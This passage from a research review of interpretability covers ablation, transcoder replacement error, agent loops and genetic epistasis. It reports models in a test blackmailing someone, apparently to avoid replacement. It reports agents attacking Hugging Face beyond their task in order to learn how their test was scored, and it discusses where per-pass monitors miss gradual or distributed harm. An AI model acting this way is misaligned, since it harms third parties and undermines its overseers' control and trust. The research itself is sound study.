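The strength of the coupling is also reflected in the weights. Ahmad and colleagues measured how closely the direction a core neuron writes to matches the direction a later component reads from. This alignment had a rank correlation of 0.73 with the size of γ_r, but it doesn't predict the sign, so it can't be used to distinguish a relay from a counterweight. It was also about as strongly correlated with a component's ordinary contribution.

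These results come from one true-or-false task, read at a single token, plus the GPT-2 test. The team chose directions whose weights promote or suppress words such as "true" and "fake", so the ratio of 52 to 16 is weak evidence about models in general. Effects can also combine non-additively even when the response to each direction is a straight line. In models with two core neurons, weakening both slightly produced a larger response than the sum of the responses to weakening each alone, apparently because the untouched neuron still carried part of the signal when only one was weakened.

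### How much repair comes from normalization?

Ahmad and colleagues reject normalization as an explanation for their results. Normalization multiplies every contribution by a positive number, so it can't turn a negative contribution into a positive one. Yet one neuron in Gemma-2-9B went from −1.42 to +0.47 on true statements when they reversed the core signal. They calculated that normalization accounted for at most 4.5 percent of the responses they checked, and in half the cases its effect was in the wrong direction.

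This figure and Rushing and Nanda's 30 percent measure different things, so they don't necessarily conflict. Rushing and Nanda removed whole heads and expressed the effect as a share of each head's contribution. Ahmad and colleagues replaced the value of one or two neurons and expressed the effect as a share of the change in a later neuron. They checked only one later neuron in each of three models. Replacing a value doesn't necessarily shrink the residual stream, as deletion usually does, and they acknowledge that their check doesn't carry over to deletion.

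In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) deleted the ten heads that contributed most to the name task in GPT-2 XL and separated the sources of repair exactly. Of the 0.97 logits of repair, 0.32 came from weaker copy suppression, 0.51 from the other heads and MLP layers, and the remaining 0.14 or so from normalization. Normalization therefore contributes to repair after deletion, at least in this model, but its share is fairly small.

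### Repair in larger and compressed models

Gupta and colleagues were mainly interested in compression, which makes models cheaper to run by storing weights less precisely or removing parts. In a Pythia model with 410 million parameters, they rounded the weights of ten attention heads to 4 bits. The heads' direct contribution fell by 1.70 logits, but the model's output fell by only 0.54, so a test score would not have shown most of the damage.

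Larger models showed less self-repair. The table shows the results for two Pythia models after the researchers ablated heads that contributed about 0.8 logits to the name task. They then repeated the ablation while keeping the outputs of the heads that normally respond to it at their usual values.

| | 410 million parameters | 12 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Direct contribution removed | 0.80 | 0.85 |
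| Loss at the output | −0.07 | 0.58 |
| Loss with backup heads held fixed | 0.08 | 0.88 |
| Loss with backup and copy-suppression heads held fixed | 0.73 | 1.02 |

The smaller model did slightly better after the ablation than before it, mostly because its copy-suppression heads suppressed less. Before the ablation, those heads subtracted about 1.1 logits, compared with 0.2 in the larger model, so there was more suppression to remove. This fits the claim that much of the compensation exists before ablation.

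The larger model still had useful backups. Holding them fixed increased the loss by 0.30 logits, even though the combined response of its remaining heads, excluding the copy-suppression heads, was only 0.07. Changes in other heads may partly cancel the backups' effect, but Gupta and colleagues haven't tested this. They also studied only the name task in detail and did not compress the copy-suppression heads.

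### Is the damage specific to the component?

Even a large drop in performance doesn't prove that the model needed what the component computed. Replacing an output pushes the residual stream away from its usual value, and some layers may be sensitive to any push of that size. Kousar and Zia (2026) tested this on image classifiers in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*. For every block they ablated, they also ran a control that shuffled the channels of the change, so that it kept its size and location but no longer matched what the block had computed.

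In the smallest MambaVision model, which combines attention and Mamba blocks, removing one block lowered accuracy by 0.34 percentage points on average. The controls lowered it by almost exactly the same amount. In DeiT-Small, which uses only attention, some real ablations lowered accuracy by up to 4.2 points more than their controls, so the test can detect when a block's content matters.

Removing all six attention blocks together from the small MambaVision model caused a 20.6-point drop, about seven times the sum of the separate drops. A control that shuffled all six changes in the same way within each stage of the network, so that they still reinforced one another, caused a 7.8-point drop. Most of the joint damage therefore depended on what the blocks computed, even though each had looked almost dispensable when tested alone.

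The controls also explained most of the interaction between pairs. Nine of the 66 pairs did reliably more damage together than separately, but for three of the four strongest pairs, shuffled changes interacted almost as much. Accuracy changes only when the top answer flips, so two small changes that are harmless separately may flip it together, regardless of what the blocks compute. It isn't clear how far this applies to language models, but the result suggests a pairwise interaction needs a size-matched control before anyone treats it as cooperation between two mechanisms.

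### What an ablation result means

If ablating a component causes a large loss in performance, and the loss is greater than in the control, that is good evidence that the model uses what the component computes. A small loss has several possible explanations, which further experiments can narrow down. In the table, A contributes 0 or 1 to the output, and B is a later component.

| Situation | Loss when A is removed | Loss when A is removed and B held fixed | B's output as A weakens |
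|---|---|---|---|
| A is irrelevant | 0 | 0 | Does not change |
| B takes over when A fails | 0 | 1 | Stays at 0, then jumps to 1 |
| B cancels 70 percent of A | 0.3 | 1 | Rises steadily from −0.7 to 0 |

Holding B fixed shows that A was contributing, and weakening A gradually shows whether B switches on or responds in proportion. If B was already doing the same job as A, as in the example with the cap, neither experiment reveals this, and one has to remove both A and B.

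Researchers can't try joint removal on every group because there are far too many, just as there are too many combinations of features to test. They therefore need either a reason to suspect a particular group, such as closely aligned weights, or an automated search for damaging combinations, like the one Bushnaq and colleagues used.

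## Replacing many layers at once

Researchers can replace parts of a network instead of removing them. If they have an interpretable replacement for every layer, such as a transcoder for each MLP layer, they can build a model from the replacements and check whether it still behaves like the original. This is harder than testing the replacements one at a time, because later ones receive inputs that earlier ones have distorted.

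### How errors accumulate

Let xₗ be the residual stream after layer l of the original model, and yₗ the stream at the same point in the replaced model. The original layer computes xₗ = F(xₗ₋₁) and its stand-in computes yₗ = G(yₗ₋₁). The difference between the two streams has two parts:

yₗ − xₗ = [F(yₗ₋₁) − F(xₗ₋₁)] + [G(yₗ₋₁) − F(yₗ₋₁)].

The first bracket is the error that would remain if the original layer processed the distorted input, and the second is the stand-in's own error. Suppose the original layer never stretches the distance between two inputs by more than a factor K, and the stand-in's own error is never larger than ε. If eₗ is the size of the total error after layer l, then

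eₗ ≤ K eₗ₋₁ + ε.

Applying this L times, starting from no error, gives a limit of ε(1 + K + K² + … + Kᴸ⁻¹).

Suppose a model has 32 layers and each stand-in adds an error equal to 5 percent of the stream's size. If K is 1 and all the errors point in the same direction, they add up to 32 × 0.05 = 1.6 times the stream's size. Errors in independent directions partly cancel, so their typical total is 0.05 × √32, or about 0.28 times the stream's size. The table also shows what happens if each layer shrinks or amplifies the errors it receives by 10 percent.

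| Each layer multiplies earlier errors by | Total if errors are independent | Total if errors align |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 0.48 |
| 1 | 0.28 | 1.6 |
| 1.1 | 2.3 | 10 |

An error of 1 is as large as the stream, so little of the original computation would remain in the worst cases. The multiplier matters more than the exact size of each error, and it may well be below 1. In many models the stream grows from layer to layer, which makes earlier errors smaller relative to it.

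In this formula, ε is the stand-in's error on distorted inputs. A stand-in trained only on the original model's activations could have a small error on those activations but a much larger ε.

### Three ways to test the same stand-ins

Bushnaq and colleagues measured this effect in their four-layer language model by replacing its MLP layers with stand-ins under three protocols. The single-layer protocol replaces only one layer. The clean-input protocol replaces all four but gives each stand-in the input the original layer would have received. The error-propagating protocol also replaces all four, but passes the outputs of earlier stand-ins on to later ones. A stand-in that computed the same function as the original layer would do about equally well under all three.

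They trained separate transcoders for each protocol. Training was end-to-end, meaning it optimized for matching the model's final output instead of each layer's output. The table shows how much the replacements increased the model's prediction error above its original 2.71 nats.

| Stand-ins | Tested as trained | Tested under another protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Transcoders trained one layer at a time | 0.13 to 0.19 | 0.56 to 0.99 with all four in place |
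| Transcoders trained on clean inputs | 0.18 at best | 2.9 to 3.5 with errors passed on |
| Transcoders trained with errors passed on | 0.32 at best | 1.6 to 2.2 with clean inputs |
| Pieces of the original weights | 0.32 to 0.42 | 0.32 to 0.42 |

These increases in loss are larger than they look. In the same model, an increase of 0.31 returns performance to its level after 8 percent of training. An increase of 3 cuts the typical probability of the correct next token by a factor of 20.

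The transcoders trained one layer at a time give the best indication of how errors add up. Four separate replacements would raise prediction error by 0.52 to 0.76 in total, and replacing all four layers together raises it only somewhat more, by 0.56 to 0.99. This result fits aligned errors if prediction error grows in proportion to the size of the error in the residual stream, and independent errors if it grows with the square, as expected for small errors in a well-calibrated model. The second interpretation seems more likely, although these errors may not be small enough for the square relationship to hold exactly. The comparison can't show whether later layers amplify errors, because they would also amplify the error from a single replaced layer, which would raise the separate figures as well as the joint one.

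The failures in the second and third rows are much worse, and Bushnaq and colleagues attribute them to compensation. Suppose two layers should each add 5 to a running total, but the first stand-in adds 3 and the second adds 7. Together they give the correct total of 10, but replacing only the first layer gives 8, and replacing only the second gives 12. Anyone who checked only the final output with both layers replaced would conclude that the stand-ins were perfect, although neither describes the layer it replaced. The total is correct because the stand-ins' errors cancel, an interaction that doesn't exist in the original model.

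The pieces of the original weights from the decomposition described earlier avoid this problem because they use the model's own architecture and were trained with random combinations of pieces removed. The tradeoff is that their error is larger than that of the best transcoders under the protocol the transcoders were trained for.

### Full replacement in a larger model

In *Circuit Tracing*, researchers at Anthropic replaced all 17 MLP layers of an 18-layer research model with a cross-layer transcoder and left the attention layers unchanged. Each transcoder feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer's MLP and every later one. The largest version had 10 million features.

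The replacement model's top prediction matched the original's on 50 percent of the test prompts. The researchers had chosen prompts on which the original predicted the next token correctly but with less than 80 percent confidence, so agreement is probably higher on ordinary text, which contains many easier tokens. If each of the 17 replacements independently preserved the top prediction 96 percent of the time, the two models would agree on about 50 percent of prompts. With 32 replaced layers, the same rate would give about 27 percent agreement.

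Replacing even one layer can make a large model perform worse. Bushnaq and colleagues cite a test in which a sparse autoencoder with 16 million features replaced the activations at a single layer of GPT-4. By their account, the modified model performed like one trained with about 10 percent of GPT-4's compute.

### Exact on one prompt

Because full replacement loses so much, researchers normally explain a prompt with a local replacement model, which gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt. Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026), in *DifFRACT*, apply the method to an image generator and list the three changes it requires:

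1. Each normalization step keeps the divisor it had on this input.
2. Each attention layer keeps the attention pattern it had on this input, so the model leaves out how that pattern arose.
3. Each MLP layer becomes its transcoder plus a fixed correction, equal to the transcoder's error on this input.

The corrections appear in the attribution graph as error nodes. They affect later features, but nothing in the graph explains where they came from.

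The local model matches the original on its own prompt however bad the stand-ins are, so the match is no evidence about any other prompt. Suppose a layer computes x² and its stand-in computes 3x − 3. On a prompt where x is 2, the layer outputs 4 and the stand-in outputs 3, so the correction is 1. The corrected stand-in, 3x − 2, is exact on this prompt, but at x = 3 it outputs 7 instead of 9. A stand-in that always outputs 0 would also be exact at x = 2, with a correction of 4.

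Changing something in both models and comparing how they respond is more informative. When the Anthropic researchers did this, the responses were fairly similar one layer later, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (where 1 means the same direction). The differences then compounded over the following layers. The direction of the response became less accurate gradually, but its size could be very far off, especially with larger dictionaries. This looks like the amplifying case in the first table. However, the researchers suspect that the frozen normalization steps are part of the cause, because they can no longer scale down a signal that has grown too large. If so, the original model would amplify errors less than the local replacement does.

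Tests that intervene on individual features are easier to pass. *Circuit Tracing* notes that when attention is frozen, a feature's direct effect on another is nearly certain to match the graph, so only indirect effects really test the graph. Over 20 prompts, the graphs' estimates of one feature's influence on another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of ablating the first feature. This is a good correlation, but it leaves many individual predictions uncertain.

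Many interventions also leave most of the original network in place. When Mazur and colleagues edit a feature, they use a transcoder only for the layer that contains it. In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained sparse replacements for the attention and MLP layers of a chess network, Leela Chess Zero. They then tested features by adding their directions to the original network's activations. These experiments can show that a feature affects the output, but not that the replacements would work together.

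Error nodes can also hide the part of a computation that safety researchers most want to see. In one test, Claude 3.5 Haiku refused a malware request that was disguised with scrambled spelling and capital letters. Almost every node on the scrambled words was an error node, so the Anthropic researchers couldn't trace what had triggered the refusal. They note that the transcoder would be more accurate on typical text, which the prompt didn't resemble.

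### Which errors matter

The recursion treats each error as a single number, but the error's direction matters too, since a large error in one direction may barely affect a later layer while a small one in another direction affects it strongly. Gurnee (2024), cited in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), found an early sign of this: replacing activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction hurt predictions more than random changes of the same size. One plausible reason is that a random change falls mostly in directions that later layers hardly use, while a reconstruction error is more likely to be a missing piece of something the model uses.

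*Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* found that a linear function of the original activations could predict about half of an autoencoder's error vector and over 90 percent of its size. Larger autoencoders also mostly failed on the same contexts as smaller ones. This makes it risky to assume that errors in different layers are independent. Neighboring layers share most of the residual stream, so their replacements may well miss the same things.

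More recent work suggests that some reconstruction error hardly affects behavior. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, kept only the most active neurons in an MLP layer for each token and set the rest to zero. On Google's Gemma 3 4B, this alone reconstructed the layer's output worse than a constant average would. They then trained one linear map to adjust the output of the remaining neurons. With this correction, the model's predictions were closer to the original's than with transcoders, although the layer's output was still considerably less accurate. They found the same pattern in other models.

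The linear map was trained partly to match the model's predictions, so it might have learned to compensate as end-to-end transcoders do. But Shabalin and Piotrowski also compared how the stand-ins respond to small changes in their inputs. In late layers, the pruned neurons' responses were at least as close to the original layer's as the transcoder's were, even without the linear map. This matters for accumulated error because every stand-in after the first in a fully replaced model receives slightly changed inputs.

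Researchers may have to choose between neurons, which behave more like the original, and transcoder features, which are easier to interpret. At their strongest activations, neurons were about as easy to interpret as transcoder features, but their weaker activations were more mixed. Transcoders were also far better at representing specific two-word phrases. When Shabalin and Piotrowski picked the best unit for each of 1,500 phrases, the transcoder feature's strongest activation was on the right phrase 76 percent of the time, while the neuron's almost never was.

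### What the remedies cost

Another remedy is to build better cross-layer transcoders. The usual designs either give each layer the same number of active features or control the number indirectly with a penalty. *Cross-Layer TopK* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead ranks the features from all 36 layers of Qwen3-8B together and keeps the 360 strongest for each token. This gives more features to the middle layers, which are the hardest to reconstruct.

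The improvement was modest. On average, the new method left 27.1 percent of the variance in the MLP layers' outputs unexplained, compared with 27.6 percent for an equal allocation and 32.2 percent for the penalty. Variance is a squared quantity, so 27 percent corresponds to an error about half as large as the output's own variation. If each MLP layer's output were a tenth the size of the residual stream, the error would be about 5 percent of the stream per layer, as in the example at the start of this section. Zhuo and colleagues also report that less of the influence in their attribution graphs comes from error nodes.

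Cross-layer features help partly because they shorten the paths through a graph. In one example from *Circuit Tracing*, about 80 percent of the important inputs came from features rather than error nodes with a cross-layer transcoder, compared with 78 percent with a separate transcoder for each layer. But 61 percent of the influence on the output could be traced back to the prompt with cross-layer features, and 37 percent without them. Path length can explain most of this difference. In another example, paths averaged 2.3 steps with cross-layer features and 3.7 without. Keeping 80 percent of the influence at each step leaves about 60 percent after 2.3 steps, while keeping 78 percent leaves about 40 percent after 3.7 steps.

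The shorter path may leave out steps that the model takes. For an analogy about Copenhagen and Denmark, the separate transcoders showed a path of seven Copenhagen features, each activating the next. The cross-layer transcoder collapsed them into features in the first layer. That makes the graph much easier to read, but if the original model strengthens the signal step by step, the graph misrepresents how it works. Training a cross-layer transcoder also takes a lot of compute. The Anthropic researchers estimate about 210 hours on an H100 GPU for a 2-billion-parameter model and over 3,800 hours for a 9-billion-parameter one, where the transcoder also has a larger dictionary and more training data.

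End-to-end training has a different drawback, which is that many sets of features can produce the same final output. Bushnaq and colleagues trained transcoders from different random starting points and measured how closely each feature resembled its best match in the other run. The average similarity was 0.81 when training rewarded accurate reconstruction of each layer, but only 0.44 when it rewarded the final output. For cross-layer transcoders, it fell from 0.61 to 0.35. They are unsure how much these numbers matter, since a network might have more than one valid decomposition. But developers who want to use stand-ins to predict a model's behavior on unfamiliar inputs should at least test them under a protocol they weren't trained for, because stand-ins that rely on one another's errors tend to fail there.

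## Behavior over long generations and agent loops

Even a perfect replacement model would describe only one forward pass, which produces one token. A long answer takes thousands of passes, and each sampled token becomes part of the input to the next pass. An agent, a model that acts through tools such as a search engine, also reads what the tools return, and it may read memory files from earlier sessions or messages from other agents.

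*Causal Agent Replay* (2026) describes this loop formally. At each step the agent has a state, which contains its instructions and the whole message history. The model samples an action from its probabilities for that state, the environment returns a result, and both become part of the next state. Someone who fully understood the forward pass could calculate the probabilities for any state, but would not know which states a run will reach, because these depend on earlier samples and on the environment. Estimating how often runs end badly normally requires running many of them, so long runs are good candidates for weak emergence.

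### Errors that lead to more errors

The simplest way to predict an agent's success on a long task from its accuracy on each step is to treat the steps as independent. An agent that gets each step right 99 percent of the time then gets 100 steps right about 37 percent of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰). *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses the same reasoning to calculate the longest task a model can complete at a given success rate. The length is ln(s)/ln(p) steps, where s is the success rate and p is the probability of getting each step right. For a success rate of one half, that is 69 steps at 99 percent accuracy and 693 steps at 99.9 percent. The formula assumes that accuracy stays constant and that the model never recovers from a mistake.

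They tested the first assumption with a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. The prompt contains a dictionary that maps common words to numbers between −99 and 99. On every turn the model receives one word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. All but the smallest Qwen3 and Gemma3 models were almost perfect on the first turn. Yet the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs within 15 turns. A constant accuracy of 99 percent per turn would have left 86 percent of the runs free of mistakes after 15 turns.

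The models were also almost perfect when they only had to look up numbers or only had to add pairs of them, even over many turns. Most of the difficulty came from doing both while keeping track of the total, so tests of the separate skills poorly predicted performance on the combined task.

Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the runs went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the model's earlier answers so that a chosen share were wrong, then measured accuracy on turn 100. With a fully correct history, accuracy was somewhat lower than on the first turn because of the long context. It fell further as the share of wrong answers rose. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfect after a correct history, but they too did worse when the history contained errors. Sinha and colleagues call this effect of earlier errors self-conditioning, and suggest that models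 trained to produce the most likely continuation of a text will continue a history full of mistakes with more mistakes.

Self-conditioning can't explain the early failures, however. Suppose a model errs on 1 percent of steps until its first mistake and on 10 percent afterwards. Its chance of a perfect 100-step run is still 37 percent, because the error rate rises only after a mistake. But the average number of mistakes rises from 1 to about 4.3. Self-conditioning therefore matters most in tasks where an agent can still recover from a mistake. The quick drop in Qwen3-32B's perfect runs must have another cause, such as the growing context.

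The effect also depends on the kind of model. Qwen3 models that reason in text before answering were no less accurate on turn 100 when every earlier answer was wrong. Their reasoning did not refer back to those answers, and the system deletes old reasoning from the history. Removing old turns from the context helped the other models, but asking models to check their earlier work gave mixed results.

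The evidence from realistic tasks is weaker. Sinha and colleagues read other researchers' notes on failed agent runs and judged that roughly 20 to 48 percent of the failures, depending on the benchmark, resembled self-conditioning. They acknowledge that judging which steps in such runs were correct is subjective. *Try Again, Don't Look Back* (2026) reports a related effect in small programming models. A model given its own failed program often wrote nearly the same program again. Starting over beat reflecting on the failure by 6.1 percentage points for a model with 1.5 billion parameters and did equally well for one with 7 billion.

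### Which sentences change the outcome

Researchers can also ask which part of a single run decided how it ended. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, did this for sentences in the written reasoning of a 14-billion-parameter model solving hard math problems. Their main method has three steps:

1. Cut the reasoning off just before a sentence and let the model continue 100 times.
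2. Keep the continuations whose next sentence means something different from the original one.
3. Compare their final answers with those from 100 continuations that include the original sentence.

A sentence is more important the further apart the two sets of answers are. Sentences that set out a plan, or expressed doubt and went back to reconsider, scored higher than those that did calculations.

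In one problem, the model had to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It first calculated 20, from five base-16 digits with four binary digits each. The right answer is 19, because a leading 6 needs only three. In sentence 13, the model switched to a plan to convert the number to decimal first, and the share of continuations that reached 19 rose sharply. An older method, which interrupts the model after each sentence and makes it answer immediately, did not detect the importance of sentence 13, because that sentence starts a calculation without giving its result. Across the 20 solutions in the study, the older method gave the highest scores to calculations, many of which earlier plans had made almost inevitable.

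This difference matters for *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (Scalena, Candussio and colleagues, 2026), which reports that a model's answer often settles in a single step, well before the reasoning ends, and that later steps leave its probability unchanged. The paper uses a method close to the older one, measuring answer probabilities at the end of each step. The result shows when the model has an answer ready, but the sentence that led to that answer may have come much earlier.

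Resampling a sentence changes little if the model would have had the same idea two sentences later, a problem that resembles the self-repair found in ablation experiments. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) therefore kept resampling until the idea no longer reappeared, and called the number of attempts its resilience. They applied this method to a test in which models blackmail someone, apparently to avoid being replaced. Statements such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations" disappeared after one to four attempts, and removing them hardly affected the decision to blackmail. Sentences that planned the blackmail had more effect. Someone reading a single transcript could easily have taken the statements about survival for the motive.

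Macar and colleagues also found that inserting sentences written by hand or copied from another run had almost no effect on whether the model blackmailed. Sentences with a similar meaning that the model itself had produced at that point had much larger effects, and some eliminated the blackmail. Experiments that insert handwritten or copied text may therefore underestimate how much the reasoning matters.

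Different ways of measuring a sentence's importance agree only loosely. Bogdan and colleagues estimated how strongly one sentence affected another both by resampling the sentence and by blocking the model's attention to it, and the two sets of estimates had an average correlation of 0.20. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) points out that resampling also takes a lot of computation. The average solution in Bogdan and colleagues' study had 144 sentences and 4,200 tokens, so generating 100 continuations from every sentence takes about 30 million tokens for one solution.

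### Behavior between copies

Some behavior has appeared only after many turns of conversation. In the system card for Claude Opus 4 (May 2025), a report on the model's testing, Anthropic described what happened when two copies talked to each other with no task. Their conversations tended to drift toward consciousness and spiritual themes, ending in what Anthropic called a "spiritual bliss" attractor state. According to a forum post, *‘Spiritual bliss’ attractor state*, nearly all open-ended conversations between copies went this way.

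An attractor is a state that a process approaches from many different starting points. A small tendency in each reply is enough to produce one. Suppose each reply closes a tenth of the gap between the current warmth of the conversation and a maximum of 10. A conversation that starts at 0 reaches 1 after one reply and 9.6 after thirty. One that starts at a hostile −20 reaches 8.7 after thirty. Someone testing single replies would find only mild warmth and miss that nearly every conversation ends in the same place. This rule is only an illustration, and nobody has shown that Claude's conversations follow it.

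The largest known case of behavior between agents occurred in July 2026, when OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The nonprofit METR sent investigators to OpenAI, and its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to work separately, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack, mainly hoping to learn how the test was scored.

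The agents first asked each other for help, and later divided the work. A few became coordinators and gave assignments to others, who often split them up and passed them on. Some agents ran experiments likely to ruin their own results, because the information would help the rest. METR thinks the group reached some milestones that a single agent probably could not have reached, however long it ran. For example, an agent whose run had ended could no longer use the findings from its last experiment, but others could. METR adds that it would take more experiments to know how difficult most of these milestones were.

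METR's account has limits. The investigators could not query the main model involved, and their records had small gaps. There was so much text that they left most of the reading to AI agents, which made mistakes. Nearly all the agents that joined were copies of one model with similar tasks, so it is hard to know how far they influenced each other. Many might have made the same choice independently given the same information.

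### Would it be enough to monitor every pass?

One reply is that a model acts only through forward passes. If a harmful run requires a harmful step, and some feature is active during that step, a monitor that checks every pass should find it. The July incident partly supports this. METR found that agents often wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, and a monitor could have looked for that thought on a single pass. Scalena and colleagues also found that a simple probe of the activations at one step could usually detect whether the model had settled on its answer.

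The reply works less well when many small influences add up. Macar and colleagues gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint pointing to a wrong answer, such as a remark that a professor favored it. They selected 40 cases in which the model gave that answer without mentioning the hint. Then they removed the hint, gave the model the opening sentences of its hinted reasoning and let it continue. The more of these sentences it received, the more often it chose the wrong answer, and the increase was usually gradual. One small difference was that the hinted model wrote "Wait" 30 percent less often.

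If 40 sentences each raise the log-odds of an answer by 0.1, starting from −2, the answer's probability rises from 12 to 88 percent, but no single sentence changes it by more than 2.5 percentage points. A monitor that flags only large changes would miss this drift. One that added up the changes would catch it, but it would be measuring the whole run rather than individual sentences.

Resampling single sentences while the hint is still present can also miss the effect, because the hint can push each new sentence in the same direction. This may be why *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) found fewer consequential steps when the prompt hinted at an answer. Across 100 questions, 58 percent of responses had at least one consequential step without the hint, compared with 15 percent with it. The difference was similar whether the hint changed the model's answer or matched the answer the model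 gave without it.

Several of the quantities in this section can't be measured from one pass alone.

| Quantity | What one pass provides | What else a monitor needs |
|---|---|---|
| Share of earlier steps that were wrong | The text of those steps, if it is still in the context | A check of each step |
| Chance that the run ends in a given way | The probabilities of the next token | Many continuations from this point |
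| Resilience of an idea | One appearance of the idea | Repeated resampling |
| End state of a conversation | One token of one reply | A long series of replies |
| Share of agents that have joined a project | What one agent has read | Records from all the agents |

A single agent's forward pass can represent the earlier text that remains in its context, so the model could have a feature for "this run has gone wrong." With several agents, the relevant facts may never appear together in one context. If two agents each do half of a harmful job, and each half looks harmless, checking their passes separately can miss the harm, much as testing an AND neuron's inputs one at a time never activates it. Monitoring every pass is useful, but someone also has to combine the results across passes and agents.

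### What only a rerun can show

A record of a run shows the order of events but not what would have happened otherwise. To find that out, researchers have to go back to some point, change one thing and let the run continue. *Bridge Evidence* (2026) does this for agents that search for documents, by deleting one of the ten documents shown at a step and replaying the rest of the run. How useful a document looked at that step did not predict how much its removal changed the run.

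A rerun needs a control, because the model's later choices are random. Suppose the last step of a task fails half the time by chance. If we change the first step of a failed run, the rerun will succeed half the time, and the first step will seem to have caused the failure. *ReplayRCA* (2026) avoids this by also replaying the original action from the same point, as a placebo. Both versions would succeed half the time, so the estimated effect would be zero. The paper uses five continuations for each version, which is few for judging a single run, since the success rate can only move in steps of 20 percentage points.

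*Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?* (2026) removes some of the randomness by reusing the random numbers the model used to sample its words. The researchers can't do this for the environment, so they have to infer its random influences from the record.

Changing one event at a time also misses redundancy, as it does in ablation experiments. According to the survey *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026), *Causal Agent Replay* uses Shapley values to detect events that duplicate or reinforce each other. For groups of agents, a method called C3 fixes the history up to one agent's message, samples other messages that agent might have sent, and follows the consequences.

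In principle, the same approach could show whether the agents in July persuaded each other or reached the same decision independently. Researchers could give copies of the model the same technical information, but tell only some of them that hundreds of others had already joined. They would need a simulated target in place of Hugging Face and access to the model, which OpenAI says it has deactivated and closed to researchers.

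## Epistasis in genetics as a precedent

In genetics, epistasis means that one mutation's effect depends on which other mutations are present. William Bateson introduced the idea in 1909 to describe genes that mask the effects of other genes. For example, one gene determines whether a Labrador's coat is black or brown, but a variant of a second gene can make the coat yellow in either case. R. A. Fisher broadened the idea in 1918. According to *Resolving discrepancies between chimeric and multiplicative measures of higher-order epistasis* (Chitra, Arnold and Raphael, 2025), he used "epistacy" for any statistical deviation from additivity, which is the interaction effect from the first section.

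### A mutation that both helps and harms

A protein is a chain of amino acids, and many mutations replace one amino acid with another. *Learning the pattern of epistasis linking genotype and phenotype in a protein* (Poelwijk, Socolich and Ranganathan, 2019) studies mutations in a fluorescent protein. One variant had a brightness of 0.85, and replacing the amino acid at position 197 lowered it to 0.28, a change of −0.57. When the variant also had a mutation at position 143, the same replacement raised brightness by 0.49. The interaction between the two mutations is 0.49 − (−0.57) = 1.06.

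This is sign epistasis, in which a mutation helps in one background (the set of other mutations present) and harms in another. A third mutation, at position 45, reduced the interaction between the first two from 1.06 to −0.01, so the three-way interaction is −1.07.

Sign epistasis can block evolution, because natural selection tends to remove a mutation that is harmful when it appears, even if it would help later. Weinreich and colleagues (2006) studied five mutations that together make bacteria highly resistant to an antibiotic. They built all 32 combinations of the mutations in the resistance enzyme. The five mutations can occur in 120 orders, but resistance increased at every step in only 18 of them. If mutations can be reversed along the way, there are about 18 billion routes. Roy (2009), in *Probing Evolutionary Repeatability*, reports that resistance rises consistently along only 27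 of these.

### All 8,192 combinations

Poelwijk and colleagues built every combination of the 13 differences between a blue fluorescent protein and a red one. The 13 changes can be made in about 6.2 billion different orders, but every intermediate is at least as bright as the red protein in only about 136,000 of them, or 0.002 percent.

The full expansion of these data has 8,192 terms, of which 260 were statistically significant. Most of these involved three or four mutations, and some involved seven. The 260 terms explained 98 percent of the variance in brightness, and the 48 most useful explained 94 percent. The 92 terms that involve at most two mutations explained only 87 percent. The protein therefore has few important interactions, but some of them are high-order.

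Poelwijk and colleagues could also estimate the important terms from a random 6 to 11 percent of the variants, by searching for a solution with few large terms. SPEX, the method described earlier for finding interactions between words, also relies on only a few terms being large.

### Interactions between whole genes

More than 80 percent of yeast genes can be removed one at a time without killing the cell, which *Inferring modulators of genetic interactions with epistatic nested effects models* attributes to redundancy. Biologists therefore have to remove genes in combination, as researchers who study backup attention heads do with heads. *mSphere of Influence* describes a survey of about 23 million gene pairs by Costanzo and colleagues (2016). They found roughly 550,000 negative interactions, where the double mutant grew worse than expected, and 350,000 positive ones. In total, about 4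 percent of the pairs interacted.

Kuzmin and colleagues (2018) then tested 195,666 triple mutants and found 3,196 negative three-way interactions, a rate of 1.6 percent. In a follow-up study, they found 2,466 among 256,861 triple mutants, or about 1 percent.

Three-way interactions can outnumber pairwise ones even if each triple is less likely to interact than each pair, because there are far more triples. *Highly Combinatorial Genetic Interaction Analysis Reveals a Multi-Drug Transporter Influence Network* cites an estimate that three-gene interactions outnumber two-gene interactions by 100 to 1. Yeast has about 6,000 genes, which form about 2,000 times as many triples as pairs, so the estimate implies that a random triple is about a twentieth as likely to interact as a random pair. A dictionary of 34 million features has about 11 million times as many triples as pairs. Even if a triple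 of features were a million times less likely to interact than a pair, three-way interactions would outnumber pairwise ones by about 11 to 1.

These counts also depend on the formula used to measure interactions. Kuzmin's team assumed that independent mutations multiply their effects on growth, but measured departures from that prediction by subtracting. Suppose normal growth is 1, each single mutant grows at 0.8, each double mutant at 0.5 and the triple mutant at 0.2. The triple mutant's growth is below the 0.24 predicted by a consistently multiplicative formula, so the interaction is negative, but above the 0.18 predicted by the mixed formula, which makes it positive. When Chitra and colleagues applied the multiplicative formula to the yeast data, 12 percent of the 7,957 reported three-way interactions changed sign.

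### One reference or an average

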